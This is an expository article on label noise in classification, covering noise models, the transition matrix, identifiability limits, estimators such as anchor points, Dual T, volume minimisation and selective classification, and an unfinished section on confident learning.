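# Diagnosing the structure of label noise from data

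## Label noise and the models used to describe it

Label noise is the mismatch between the labels recorded in a dataset and the labels its examples ought to have. It mainly affects supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples to classify new ones. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines, broken sensors and deliberate manipulation among its causes. Methods for learning from noisy labels usually assume that the errors follow some pattern. Diagnosing label noise means finding out which pattern they actually follow, often from the noisy labels alone. The problem is the same whether the labels name objects in photographs or record which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

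Suppose a volunteer sorts photographs of pets into cats and dogs. Each photograph has a true label, the animal that stood in front of the camera, and a noisy label, whatever the volunteer typed. The two mostly agree. But out of every 100 cat photographs the volunteer marks 10 as dogs, and out of every 100 dog photographs the volunteer marks 20 as cats:

| | Labelled cat | Labelled dog |
|---|---|---|
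| **True cat** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **True dog** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

This table is the transition matrix, T. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i receives the label j, so each row sums to one. If the probabilities vary between examples, each example x has its own matrix, T(x). The layout varies between papers. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, use rows for the true class, as above, while *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) uses columns.

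The table is easy to fill in when the animals in the photographs are known, but there is no direct way to do it from the volunteer's labels alone.

### From uniform to adversarial noise

Under uniform noise, every label flips with the same probability, regardless of the example's class or features. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced this model in 1988 as "random classification noise", and much of the later literature calls it symmetric noise. A volunteer labeling photos of cats and dogs would produce it if their finger slipped on one photo in ten, regardless of the animal or how blurry the photo was. With two classes, the flip rate has to stay below one half, because at one half the label carries no information about the true class. With more than two classes, every wrong label is equally likely.

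Class-conditional noise lets the error rate depend on the true class but not on the example's features. The table above describes this kind of noise, provided each class's rates apply to every example in that class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes similarity between classes as a typical cause and gives crowdsourced image labelling as the standard case. With two classes, theorists normally require the two flip rates to sum to less than one, so one of them may exceed one half, as Diochnos points out. For example, if 60 percent of cats are labelled "dog" but only 10 percent of dogs are labelled "cat", the label "cat" is still strong evidence of a cat.

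With instance-dependent noise, error rates depend on the example itself as well as on its true class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) justifies this model on the grounds that hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs get more wrong labels than easy ones. Class-conditional noise is the special case in which the transition matrix T(x) is the same for every x, and uniform noise is the case in which every class also has the same error rate. The instance-dependent model is probably the most realistic of the three for human labellers, but *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* describes the class-conditional assumption as standard in the literature.

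Learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from examples, adds two models that limit the amount of error with few assumptions about its cause. The first, bounded noise or Massart noise, applies to binary labels and lets the flip rate vary freely from example to example, up to a fixed bound below one half. Uniform noise is the special case in which the rate is constant. Class-conditional noise is bounded only if both of its flip rates are within the bound, so the 60 percent example above does not qualify.

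Adversarial noise limits the overall noise rate but not the rate at each example. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) defines it as label corruption by an adversary who can change any labels, up to a fixed fraction of the total, but cannot alter the examples. Depending on the version, the adversary either sees the sample before choosing which labels to corrupt or must fix a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) treats both versions.

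The difference between the two limits matters for rare cases. Suppose one photograph in a hundred shows a hairless cat. An adversary who can change 1 percent of the labels can mark every hairless cat as a dog, which leaves the dataset 99 percent correct but useless on hairless cats. Bounded noise with rates of up to 40 percent can corrupt far more labels in total, but with enough photographs of hairless cats, most of their labels will still be right. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) draws the same contrast in general form, noting that bounded noise constrains the bias at each point, while adversarial noise can concentrate on rare cases.

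How much label noise a learner can tolerate also depends on whether chance or the adversary picks the examples. Diochnos describes an intermediate model, malicious classification noise, in which a coin toss decides which labels the adversary may change. A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements can tolerate rates of this noise close to one half, if it knows an upper bound on the rate. In a worked example where the adversary picks the targets, a budget slightly above half the permitted error can defeat the same learner.

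Applied papers often sort label noise into "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", by analogy with missing data. Diochnos classes random instance-dependent noise as "at random", whereas Frénay and Verleysen, in an older taxonomy, class it as "not at random". The terms are therefore ambiguous unless a paper defines them.

### The central equation

Two kinds of uncertainty meet in a noisy label. A blurred photograph may leave open which animal it shows, and the volunteer may make a mistake on top of that. The clean class posterior, written p(x) here, is the list of probabilities of each true label given the features x. The noisy class posterior, q(x), is the same list for the noisy label. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, state the relation between them, on which most of the field depends:

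q(x) = T(x)ᵀ p(x)

The formula uses the transpose because the sum runs down a column of T. To get the probability of the label "cat", we multiply the probability of each true class by the chance that it is labelled "cat", then add the results. For a photograph that is a cat with probability 0.6, the table above gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 that the label is "cat".

With unlimited noisy data, one could learn the left side of the equation, q(x), for every x. In practice most photographs appear once, so a model has to estimate q(x) by pooling similar ones. Neither T(x) nor p(x) is observed, only the result of combining them.

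Liu and colleagues use a binary example to show that this settles little. Let p be the probability that the true label is positive, e₊ the probability that a true positive is labeled negative, and e₋ the probability that a true negative is labeled positive. The probability that the noisy label is positive is then (1 − e₊) × p + e₋ × (1 − p).

- In the first case the example is certainly positive, so p = 1, and both flip rates are 0.3. The result is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.
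- In the second case p = 0.7, e₊ = 0.1 and e₋ = 0.233. The result is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3, which is again 0.7.

In another possible case, there is no noise: p = 0.7 and nobody makes mistakes. So a noisy probability of 0.7 fits a perfectly clear cat and a careless volunteer, a hazy photograph and a fairly careful volunteer, or a hazy photograph and a volunteer who makes no mistakes. Collecting more data with one label per photograph would give a more precise estimate of the 0.7 but would not show which explanation is correct.

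Counting unknowns shows that the problem is general. With K classes, q(x) gives K − 1 independent known numbers at each x. The right side has K − 1 unknowns in p(x) and K(K − 1) in T(x). With ten classes, there are 9 known numbers and 99 unknowns. Class-conditional noise reduces the number of unknowns because the same T applies to every example. But each new example still adds as many unknowns as equations, so there are always K(K − 1) more unknowns than equations. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that even when noise does not depend on features, the true noise rates are not identifiable without further structural assumptions. A common assumption is that there are anchor points, which are examples that belong to one class with probability one.

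### Identifying, estimating and testing

The 0.7 example is a failure of identification, which people often confuse with two other difficulties. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of observable data. Liu and colleagues apply this definition to T(x) and p(x) together, ignoring only differences that come from swapping the names of the classes. The definition does not depend on sample size. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term in 1949, wanted to separate the variability of finite samples from the limits on what can be learned "even from an infinite number of observations" (quoted in *A general theory of identification*, 2020). Manski (2022) writes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that identification sets an upper bound on what anyone can learn from finite data.

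Estimation is about how close one gets to that bound with the available data. For example, suppose uniform noise flips binary labels at rate e, and a classifier has a true error rate of R. The classifier disagrees with a noisy label either when the label is right and the classifier is wrong, with probability (1 − e)R, or when the label is wrong and the classifier is right, with probability e(1 − R). The total is e + R(1 − 2e). If one of the candidate classifiers is perfect, its R is zero, so it disagrees with the noisy labels at rate e, and no other candidate has a lower rate. The lowest disagreement rate therefore equals the noise rate. Diochnos describes a procedure from Angluin and Laird that uses this fact to find a safe upper bound on e. The number of examples it needs grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2e)². The noise rate is identifiable at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.45, but that factor rises from about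 1.6 to 25 to 100.

The noise rate can be identified here only under the assumption that one of the candidates is perfect. Without that assumption, a lowest disagreement rate of 0.3 could come from 30 percent noise and a perfect classifier, or from 20 percent noise and a classifier that is wrong one time in six.

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, asked whether an efficient algorithm can test if a training set satisfies a given noise model. They observe that a direct test for uniform noise is impossible, because it would require the label probabilities at every x, and no example appears twice. Their procedure must instead accept with high probability if the data follow the assumed model, and whenever it accepts, it returns a classifier whose error is guaranteed to be close to the best in its family. Data that violate the noise model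 can still pass, so acceptance does not show which process produced the label errors.

Identification problems also limit testing. In the 0.7 example, the first case is compatible with uniform noise and the second is not, but both give the same observable probability, so no test on that probability could tell them apart. Data can still contradict some assumptions. If every label flips with probability 0.3, no group of photographs chosen by its features can carry the label "cat" more than about 70 percent of the time. A large group labeled "cat" 95 percent of the time would refute the assumption, even though T remains unidentified.

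### Why the pattern matters

Uniform noise is fairly harmless. In the formula e + R(1 − 2e), the factor 1 − 2e is positive whenever e is below one half, so a classifier with a lower true error also disagrees less often with the noisy labels. At 30 percent noise, classifiers with true error rates of 5 and 10 percent disagree with the labels 32 and 34 percent of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2. With K classes, Zhu and colleagues show that uniform noise leaves the best classifier unchanged as long as the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K, which is 90 percent for ten classes. In their simulations, accuracy held up until near that threshold and then dropped sharply. They also proved that noise leaves the best classifier unchanged for every possible clean posterior only if the errors at each x are spread evenly over the wrong classes. Bounded noise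 meets that condition for binary labels, since its flip rate at x does not depend on the class.

Class-conditional noise can change which class is the best prediction. Suppose 40 percent of cats are mislabeled "dog" and no dogs are mislabeled "cat". A photograph that shows a cat with probability 0.6 then has the label "cat" with probability 0.36, so a classifier that learns the noisy labels perfectly will predict "dog". Someone who knows T can recover the true probability by inverting the central equation to p = (q − e₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋), which here gives 0.36/0.6 = 0.6. The denominator is positive because the two rates must sum to less than one.

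Noise correction can fail in practice even when T is known exactly. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave neural networks the exact T and trained them with forward correction, which multiplies a model's predicted clean probabilities by the transpose of T before comparing them with the noisy labels. With unlimited data, this method recovers the best classifier. In their experiments, accuracy rose early in training, then fell back to the level of training without correction. They attribute the fall to networks memorising a finite set of noisy labels. A poor result from a correction method is therefore weak evidence that its estimate of T was wrong.

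When noise is less structured, some error may remain no matter how much data is used, as Zhu and colleagues prove for instance-dependent noise. For adversarial noise models, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the error any learner can achieve.

The practical effect of a wrong assumption is less clear. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found a substantial performance gap between uniform and instance-dependent noise for methods that estimate a single T. However, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* cites work in which the class-conditional assumption proved effective even where noise may vary across examples. These findings need not conflict, because the harm presumably depends on how far and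 where T(x) differs from a single T. One noisy label per example is not enough, in general, to determine this.

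## Estimating class-conditional noise rates from single labels

With only one label per example, many different T can fit the data even if the noise is class-conditional. To choose one, each estimator below adds an assumption about the examples, usually that some of them clearly belong to one class.

### Why a constant T is still ambiguous

Suppose a second volunteer's T has the rows (0.8, 0.2) for cats and (0.3, 0.7) for dogs. Suppose also that no photograph is completely clear, so the clean probability of "cat" runs from 0.1 for the most dog-like photograph to 0.9 for the most cat-like one. By the central equation, the noisy probability of "cat" then runs from 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

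Unlimited noisy data would reveal this range, but many matrices T could produce it. If the volunteer makes no mistakes, the clean probabilities run from 0.35 to 0.75. If T has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.35, 0.65), they run from 0 to 1. If we exclude matrices that swap the two names, T fits the data whenever its error rates are at most 25 percent for cats and 35 percent for dogs. The data therefore set upper limits on the error rates but don't determine them.

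The same happens with any number of classes. If A is an invertible K × K matrix whose rows sum to one, replacing T with A⁻¹T and p(x) with Aᵀp(x) leaves q(x) unchanged at every x, because the two changes cancel in the central equation. The new pair is a valid explanation as long as none of its probabilities is negative. A has K(K − 1) free entries, which is exactly the number by which unknowns exceed equations under class-conditional noise.

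*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) shows that when a neural network and a transition matrix T are learned together, minimizing the training loss alone cannot identify T. The network predicts clean-label probabilities, T converts them to noisy-label probabilities, and training compares the result with the noisy labels. Every pair of network and T whose product gives the correct noisy-label probabilities reaches the same minimum loss, including the pair in which T is the identity matrix and the network predicts the noisy labels.

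### Mixture proportions and irreducibility

Clayton Scott and several co-authors treated each of the volunteer's two piles of photographs as a mixture. The pile labelled "cat" contains cats and some dogs, and the pile labelled "dog" contains dogs and some cats. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, thought in terms of mixtures because they wanted to train a detector to tell neutrons from gamma rays, and even a laboratory can hardly obtain a pure sample of either.

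Finding the shares in such a pile is a case of mixture proportion estimation. A distribution F is a mixture of two others, F = (1 − κ)G + κH, and the task is to estimate κ from samples of F and H, with none from G. This is impossible without an assumption about G, because G might itself contain some H. If 30 percent of F comes from H, one could equally attribute only 20 percent to H and count the other 10 percent as part of G.

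Irreducibility is the assumption that H makes up no part of G. Under this assumption, κ is the largest share of F that H could make up, which equals the lowest value of the density ratio f(x)/h(x). For example, if a kind of photograph is only a fifth as common in F as in H, then H can make up at most a fifth of F.

For label noise, Blanchard and colleagues take the "cat" pile as F and the "dog" pile as H, since anyone can sample from both. Let κ₁ be the largest share of the "dog" pile that fits into the "cat" pile, and κ₂ the largest share of the "cat" pile that fits into the "dog" pile. The share of dogs in the "cat" pile is κ₁(1 − κ₂)/(1 − κ₁κ₂), and swapping κ₁ and κ₂ gives the share of cats in the "dog" pile. T follows from these shares and the sizes of the piles by Bayes' rule. The result is correct if the two shares sum to less than one and the true classes are mutually irreducible,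 meaning that neither contains a share of the other.

According to Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, irreducibility holds exactly when the clean posterior probability of the class in question comes arbitrarily close to one. The anchor-point condition is stricter because it requires examples whose clean probability is exactly one. Two bell curves with equal spread and different centres satisfy only the weaker condition, because far out on each side the clean probability of the nearer class approaches one but never reaches it. If one curve is wider than the other, it has the higher density far out on both sides, so the clean probability of the narrower class has a ceiling below one and neither condition holds for that class.

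For any two distinct piles there is exactly one mutually irreducible explanation, and Blanchard and colleagues show that it is the one with the most label noise. In the example above it is the matrix with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.35, 0.65), which is wrong. They defend choosing this explanation by proving that no other rule works for every pair of distinct piles, treats the classes alike, responds smoothly to changes in the noise, and recovers any pair of classes it treats as clean after they are mixed slightly. That makes it a reasonable default, but because a mutually irreducible explanation exists for any two distinct piles, the piles alone can never show that the assumption is false.

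Irreducibility can fail because no features make a class certain. Zhu and colleagues give the examples of purchases, which a customer's demographic features never make certain, and reports of underreported conditions such as smoking. The estimate of κ is then too high, and more data will not correct it. Their remedy requires knowing, from outside the data, the highest clean probability s within some region. Multiplying the lowest density ratio in that region by s gives the correct κ. They suggest that an annotator with expertise in only some of the examples could supply a bound on s. In the photograph example, someone who knew that the clearest photographs were only 90 percent clear could recover the true T exactly.

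### Reading T off anchor points

The best-known estimator for many classes is simpler. At an anchor point for class i, p(x) has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the central equation reduces to q(x) = row i of T. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, separated the work into two phases, first estimating T and then using it to correct the training loss. The first phase goes as follows:

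1. Train a model on the noisy labels to estimate q(x).
2. For each class i, find the example to which the model gives the highest probability of the label i.
3. Take all the model's label probabilities for that example as row i of T.

With the second volunteer, step 2 finds the photograph whose clean probability of "cat" is 0.9. Even a perfect model then gives 0.75 in step 3 instead of the true 0.8. For dogs it gives 0.65 instead of 0.7. In general, the estimator returns LT instead of T, where row i of L is the clean posterior of the example chosen for class i. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2019) derive this in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* and show that small errors in T can change which class is most probable. In their five-class example, changing two entries of T, by 2 percent of the sum of all entries, moves the most probable true class from the fourth to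 the third.

Real models add another error, often in the opposite direction. Neural networks trained on noisy labels tend to be overconfident, so a network might give the clearest cat a noisy probability of 0.98 when the correct value is 0.75. The noise estimate in step 3 would then be close to zero. Step 2 makes this worse because it picks the highest of many imperfect estimates, which is likely to be too high. On some datasets, Patrini and colleagues therefore used the 97th percentile instead of the maximum. In *Dual T*, Yao and colleagues (2020) object that choosing the percentile requires clean data or prior knowledge.

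Xia and colleagues tested the effect of missing anchor points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They removed the 20 percent of images with the highest estimated clean probability from each class, then added 50 percent uniform noise. The accuracy of Patrini's method fell from 44.7 to 39.3 percent, which they take as evidence that the method needs anchor points. However, the accuracy of Decoupling, a comparison method that does not use T, fell by about as much, from 29.2 to 24.0 percent. Much of the drop may therefore come from losing the clearest training images.

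### Repairs to the anchor estimator

Xia and colleagues' own fix, T-revision, starts from the anchor estimate of T and learns a correction to it together with the classifier. Each example's loss is weighted by the predicted clean probability of its label divided by the predicted noisy probability. With the true T and accurate predictions, the weighted loss converges to the loss on clean labels. Xia and colleagues also assume, without proof, that minimising this loss moves a wrong T towards the true one. Training stops when the predictions best match a held-out set of noisy labels, but this set cannot show whether T is correct, because every combination of T and clean-label probabilities whose product gives the right noisy-label probabilities fits it equally well.

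Dual T addresses the network's overconfidence by introducing an intermediate label, the network's predicted class, and splitting T into two factors. The first is the usual anchor estimate, taken from the network's probabilities. The second comes from counting how often each predicted class occurs with each noisy label. Suppose the network gives its clearest cat photograph probabilities of 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog". Of the photographs it classifies as cats, 78 percent are labeled "cat", as are 32 percent of those it classifies as dogs. The estimated probability that a cat is labeled "cat" is then 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.757, which is much closer to the true 0.8 than the anchor estimate of 0.95.

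Dual T assumes that, once the network's prediction is known, the true class gives no further information about the noisy label. This holds if the predictions exactly match either the noisy labels or the true labels, but between those cases it is only an approximation. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, Dual T had a lower error than the anchor estimator on three of four image datasets at every sample size. On CIFAR-100, it could do worse with small samples because they had too few images per class for reliable counts.

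*Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the anchor-point condition through volume minimisation. With three classes, every list of three probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one class. Multiplying by Tᵀ maps this triangle to a smaller one, which has the rows of T as its corners and contains all the noisy posteriors. Infinitely many triangles enclose these posteriors, and the method picks the smallest. It trains a network and T together, with a penalty on the logarithm of the determinant of T, which measures the volume. It also constrains T so that the correct label remains the most frequent one for each class.

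The smallest triangle is the right one if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered". To see what this requires, draw the triangle of clean probabilities and the largest circle that fits inside it:

- The region spanned by the clean posteriors must contain the whole circle.
- No rotated copy of the triangle around the same circle may also contain that region.

The circle touches each side at its midpoint, where one class has probability zero and the other two have one half each. The condition therefore requires, for each class, photographs that are certainly not of that class, rather than photographs that certainly are. A dataset with clean posteriors of (0.7, 0.3, 0) in all six orders satisfies the condition, even though no photograph has a probability above 0.7 of belonging to any class.

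With two classes, the triangle becomes a line segment and the condition is again the anchor-point condition. The shortest segment that covers noisy probabilities from 0.35 to 0.75 gives the same wrong answer as the anchor estimator, so volume minimisation is no improvement when people choose between two answers. It is still used with more classes. *DELTA* (2025) applies the same penalty to estimate T when training image generators on noisy labels.

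Total variation regularisation, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the fact that noise makes examples look more alike. In the running example, the clearest cat and the clearest dog differ by 0.8 in their clean probability of "cat" but by only 0.4 in their noisy probability. Multiplying by a transition matrix can never move two lists of probabilities further apart. So the method rewards the network for predictions that differ as much as possible between random pairs of examples, while requiring that those predictions, multiplied by the transition matrix T, still fit the noisy labels. It doesn't need to locate an anchor point or read a probability off a single example. But its proof assumes that anchor points exist, and without them the method overestimates how much the clean probabilities differ. In the running example, it scores clean probabilities of 0 and 1 higher than the true 0.1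 and 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues compared most of these methods on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100. The table gives the percentage of probability that each estimate misplaces, averaged over the rows of T. In pair flips, each class loses labels to only one other class. One version of total variation regularisation updates T by gradient descent, and the other keeps a running count of the network's predictions against the noisy labels.

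| Estimator | CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | CIFAR-10, 40% pair flips | CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | CIFAR-100, 40% pair flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor estimator | 47.6 | 39.1 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| T-revision | 43.1 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| Dual T | 3.0 | 19.4 | 17.1 | 33.3 |
| Total variation, gradient | 3.2 | 1.6 | 13.1 | 37.8 |
| Total variation, counts | 6.9 | 8.5 | 26.5 | 29.5 |

An estimator that always returned the identity matrix, meaning no noise, would have an error of about 50 percent under uniform noise and 40 percent under pair flips. The anchor estimator did hardly better, so the overconfident networks had in effect produced the identity matrix. T-revision barely changed this result under pair flips. On CIFAR-100, none of the methods was accurate under pair flips. The version with counts also estimated noise where the experimenters had added none, with an error of 22 percent on unaltered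 CIFAR-100.

This comparison does not include volume minimisation. Li and colleagues report that its relative error is about 0.25 on CIFAR-100 with 45 percent pair flips, against about 0.75 for earlier methods including Dual T. An error of 0.25 is about 12.5 on the table's scale, though the set-ups differ. They identify estimating the noisy posterior as the remaining bottleneck. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) avoids anchor points by comparing the labels of nearest neighbours, which is closely related to collecting several labels per example.

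### Reading T off a selected group

In September 2026 Xabier de Juan, Santiago Mazuelas, Yilun Zhu and Clayton Scott proposed to read each row of T off a group of examples instead of a single one. Their paper, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, looks for a rule h for each class j that accepts some examples and rejects the rest. The ideal rule solves this problem:

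minimise P(noisy label ≠ j | h accepts x), subject to P(h accepts x) ≥ γ

The rule must accept at least a fraction γ of the data. Row j of the estimate is the share of each label among the accepted examples. The method does not require accurate probabilities for individual examples.

The choice of γ involves a tradeoff between bias and sampling error. Suppose there are 50,000 photographs from the second volunteer, now including some with clean probabilities above 0.9. The clearest 2 percent have an average clean probability of 0.97, and the clearest 10 percent an average of 0.92. Accepting 2 percent gives an expected estimate of 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.785, with a standard error of about 0.013 from the 1,000 accepted photographs. Accepting 10 percent reduces the standard error to 0.006 but lowers the expected estimate to 0.76, further from the true value of 0.8.

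The ideal rule is unknown, so the paper gives two ways to approximate it. Algorithm 1 uses a ranking:

1. Split the noisy data into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a model to score how likely an example is to have the label j rather than any other.
3. Sort the second part by score. Among all cut-offs that accept at least N₊ examples, choose the one with the highest share of label j.
4. Take the label shares above that cut-off as row j, and repeat for the other classes.

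An overconfident model does little harm here as long as it ranks the examples correctly. Algorithm 2 replaces the ranking with classifiers that accept or reject each example. The penalty is 1 for accepting an example with a label other than j and c for rejecting any example, so a low c makes the classifier reject more. The algorithm trains one classifier for each of several values of c, then keeps the one whose accepted examples in the second part of the data have the highest share of label j, again subject to the minimum N₊.

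The recommended way to choose N₊ is to plot the share of label j against the number of accepted examples. The share typically fluctuates at first, settles on a plateau near the true rate, and drops once other classes enter the group. Choosing N₊ at the far end of the plateau gives the most examples with little loss of purity. However, a plateau does not prove that the group is pure, because a large group of equally ambiguous photographs would also produce one.

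#### The error bound

For a given rule, with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples used for counting, every entry of row j satisfies

|T_ji − T̂_ji| ≤ C × (R + ε) + √(2 log(K/δ) / m)

The last term is the variance, and m is the number of accepted examples. The rest is the bias. R is the smallest share of other true classes in any group that makes up at least γ of the data. R goes to zero as γ does if there are anchor points; otherwise, some bias can remain however much data one collects. The term ε measures how far the learned rule falls short of the ideal one on the noisy labels.

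The factor C equals 2/(T_jj − max T_lj), where the maximum runs over the other classes l. It is finite and positive only if each diagonal entry of T is the largest in its column, meaning that no other class gets the label j at as high a rate as class j does. The estimator needs this condition because it uses only the noisy labels to assess purity. Suppose cats get the label "cat" 40 percent of the time and dogs get it 45 percent of the time. Then the group with the highest share of "cat" labels would consist of dogs. If cats got the label 45 percent of the time and dogs 40 percent, the method would work in principle, but an impure group would have almost the same share of "cat" labels as a pure one. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues instead assume that each diagonal entry is the largest in its row.

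For the second volunteer, C is 2/(0.8 − 0.3) = 4. If the clearest cat has a clean probability of 0.9, the bound allows a bias of up to 0.4, although the actual bias is 0.05. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so it can be far above the typical error. It is mainly useful for showing how the error changes with the noise. With ten classes and 20 percent uniform noise, C is about 2.6. If 45 percent of each class's labels flip to one neighbouring class, C rises to 20.

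The paper presents this as the first finite-sample guarantee for estimating T, and its error shrinks at a different rate from that of anchor estimation. Anchor estimation relies on estimating a class posterior at a single point, where the best possible error can shrink as slowly as n^(−α/(2α+d)), with n the number of examples, d the number of features and α the smoothness of the posterior. This rate slows as d grows, an effect known as the curse of dimensionality. With α = 1 and d = 10 it is n^(−1/12), so halving the error takes 4,096 times as many examples.

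At a fixed γ, the variance term of the new estimator shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes only four times as many examples. Removing the bias requires shrinking γ too, which slows convergence. If R falls in proportion to γ, the best choice of γ makes both R and the variance term shrink like n^(−1/3), so halving them takes eight times as many examples. Neither rate depends on the number of features, but ε may, since a good rule can be harder to learn with more features. The bounds for the two algorithms also divide the learning error by γ, so accepting 1 percent of the data multiplies that error by 100.

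#### The experiments

De Juan and colleagues tested the algorithms on four datasets to which they had added class-conditional noise. On handwritten digits (MNIST) and a table of letter shapes (Letter), the errors of both algorithms fell steadily as the sample grew, in line with a reference method that started from the true T and used features learned from clean labels. The anchor estimator's error levelled off. When they varied the number of features on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 1,000, the anchor estimator got worse and the new algorithms stayed about the same.

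The next table shows the mean absolute error per entry of T under 20 percent uniform noise. The "no noise" column gives the error of always estimating T as the identity matrix, which is 0.4/K if the mean covers all entries.

| Dataset and classifier | "No noise" | Anchor estimator | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
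| MNIST, neural network | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Letter, random forest | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Letter, logistic regression | 0.015 | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| Satellite, random forest | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Satellite, logistic regression | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.085 |

The gain is large on Letter with random forests and small in most other rows. With logistic regression, a weak classifier for these data, none of the three methods beat the "no noise" answer on Letter or Satellite. The choice of classifier seems to matter at least as much as the choice of estimator. The anchor estimator also did far better on CIFAR-10 here than in the 2021 comparison. The noise was lighter, and the pretrained features probably also helped by limiting the model's ability to memorise wrong labels.

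When 45 percent of labels were flipped to a neighbouring class, the anchor estimator beat Algorithm 1 in four of seven combinations of dataset and classifier, and beat both algorithms in two. The authors also tried a different random error rate for each class. In those tests, at least one of their algorithms beat the anchor estimator every time, though only by 0.020 to 0.021 on Satellite with random forests. The authors expect difficulties with rare classes. Computation also grows with the number of classes, and Algorithm 2 had to solve 520 classification problems for the 26 letters.

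### The assumption that none of them checks

All these estimators assume that T is the same for every example of a class. The experiments that measure errors in T cannot test this assumption because they use noise generated from a single matrix. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also used Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors. Its true T is unknown, so they could report only classification accuracy, which rose by at most a few percentage points over earlier methods based on T. Li and colleagues interpret their result as a sign of some robustness to instance-dependent noise, but this claim is about the classifier, not T.

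Suppose half the cat photographs are sharp and half are blurred, and a volunteer mislabels 5 percent of the sharp ones and 35 percent of the blurred ones as "dog". The average error rate for cats is then 20 percent. The volunteer labels 5 percent of dogs "cat", whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. An anchor estimator uses the photographs most likely to have the label "cat", which are the sharp cats, so it estimates an error rate of 5 percent for all cats. The selective estimator does the same whenever the sharp cats fill its quota. Volume minimisation and total variation regularisation can reach the same T by treating the extra errors as ambiguity. A blurred cat has the label "cat" with probability 0.65, which the wrong T fits exactly if the model gives the photograph a two-thirds probability of being a cat and a one-third probability of being a dog.

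## How confident learning finds and counts label errors

The estimators above return only error rates, while confident learning also tries to identify which labels are wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate how many examples of each true class carry each label, then use those counts to decide which examples to remove. The method needs only the noisy labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier. Like the anchor-point estimators, it assumes class-conditional noise.

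### From predicted probabilities to a transition matrix

1. Split the data into parts, train on all but one and predict the part left out, until every example has probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class j, set a threshold t_j equal to the average probability of j among the examples labelled j. An example's probability for its own label is its self-confidence, so t_j is the average self-confidence of the class.
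3. Count an example as truly belonging to class j if its probability of j is at least t_j. If it clears several thresholds (a "collision"), count it under whichever of those classes has the highest probability. If it clears none, leave it out. The resulting table of counts is the confident joint.
4. Scale the counts so that the total for each label equals the number of examples with that label, then divide by the size of the dataset. This gives the estimated joint distribution of true and noisy labels.
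5. Divide each true class's entries by their sum to get its row of T.

Step 1 guards against the model memorising wrong labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls this step a design choice rather than a requirement and asks whether it is necessary.

In an example with eight photographs, four are labeled "cat", and the model gives them cat-probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The other four are labeled "dog", with dog-probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Both sets average 2.6/4 = 0.65, so the threshold for each class is 0.65.

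Three of the photographs labelled "cat" clear the cat threshold. The fourth has a dog probability of 0.8, so it counts as a dog. Two of the photographs labelled "dog" clear the dog threshold, and the last has a cat probability of 0.7, so it counts as a cat. The photograph with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 clears neither threshold and is not counted.

The counts are therefore (3, 1) for the label "cat" and (1, 2) for the label "dog". The first pair already sums to four. The second sums to three, so step 4 multiplies it by 4/3:

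| | Count: labelled cat | Count: labelled dog | Joint: labelled cat | Joint: labelled dog | T: labelled cat | T: labelled dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
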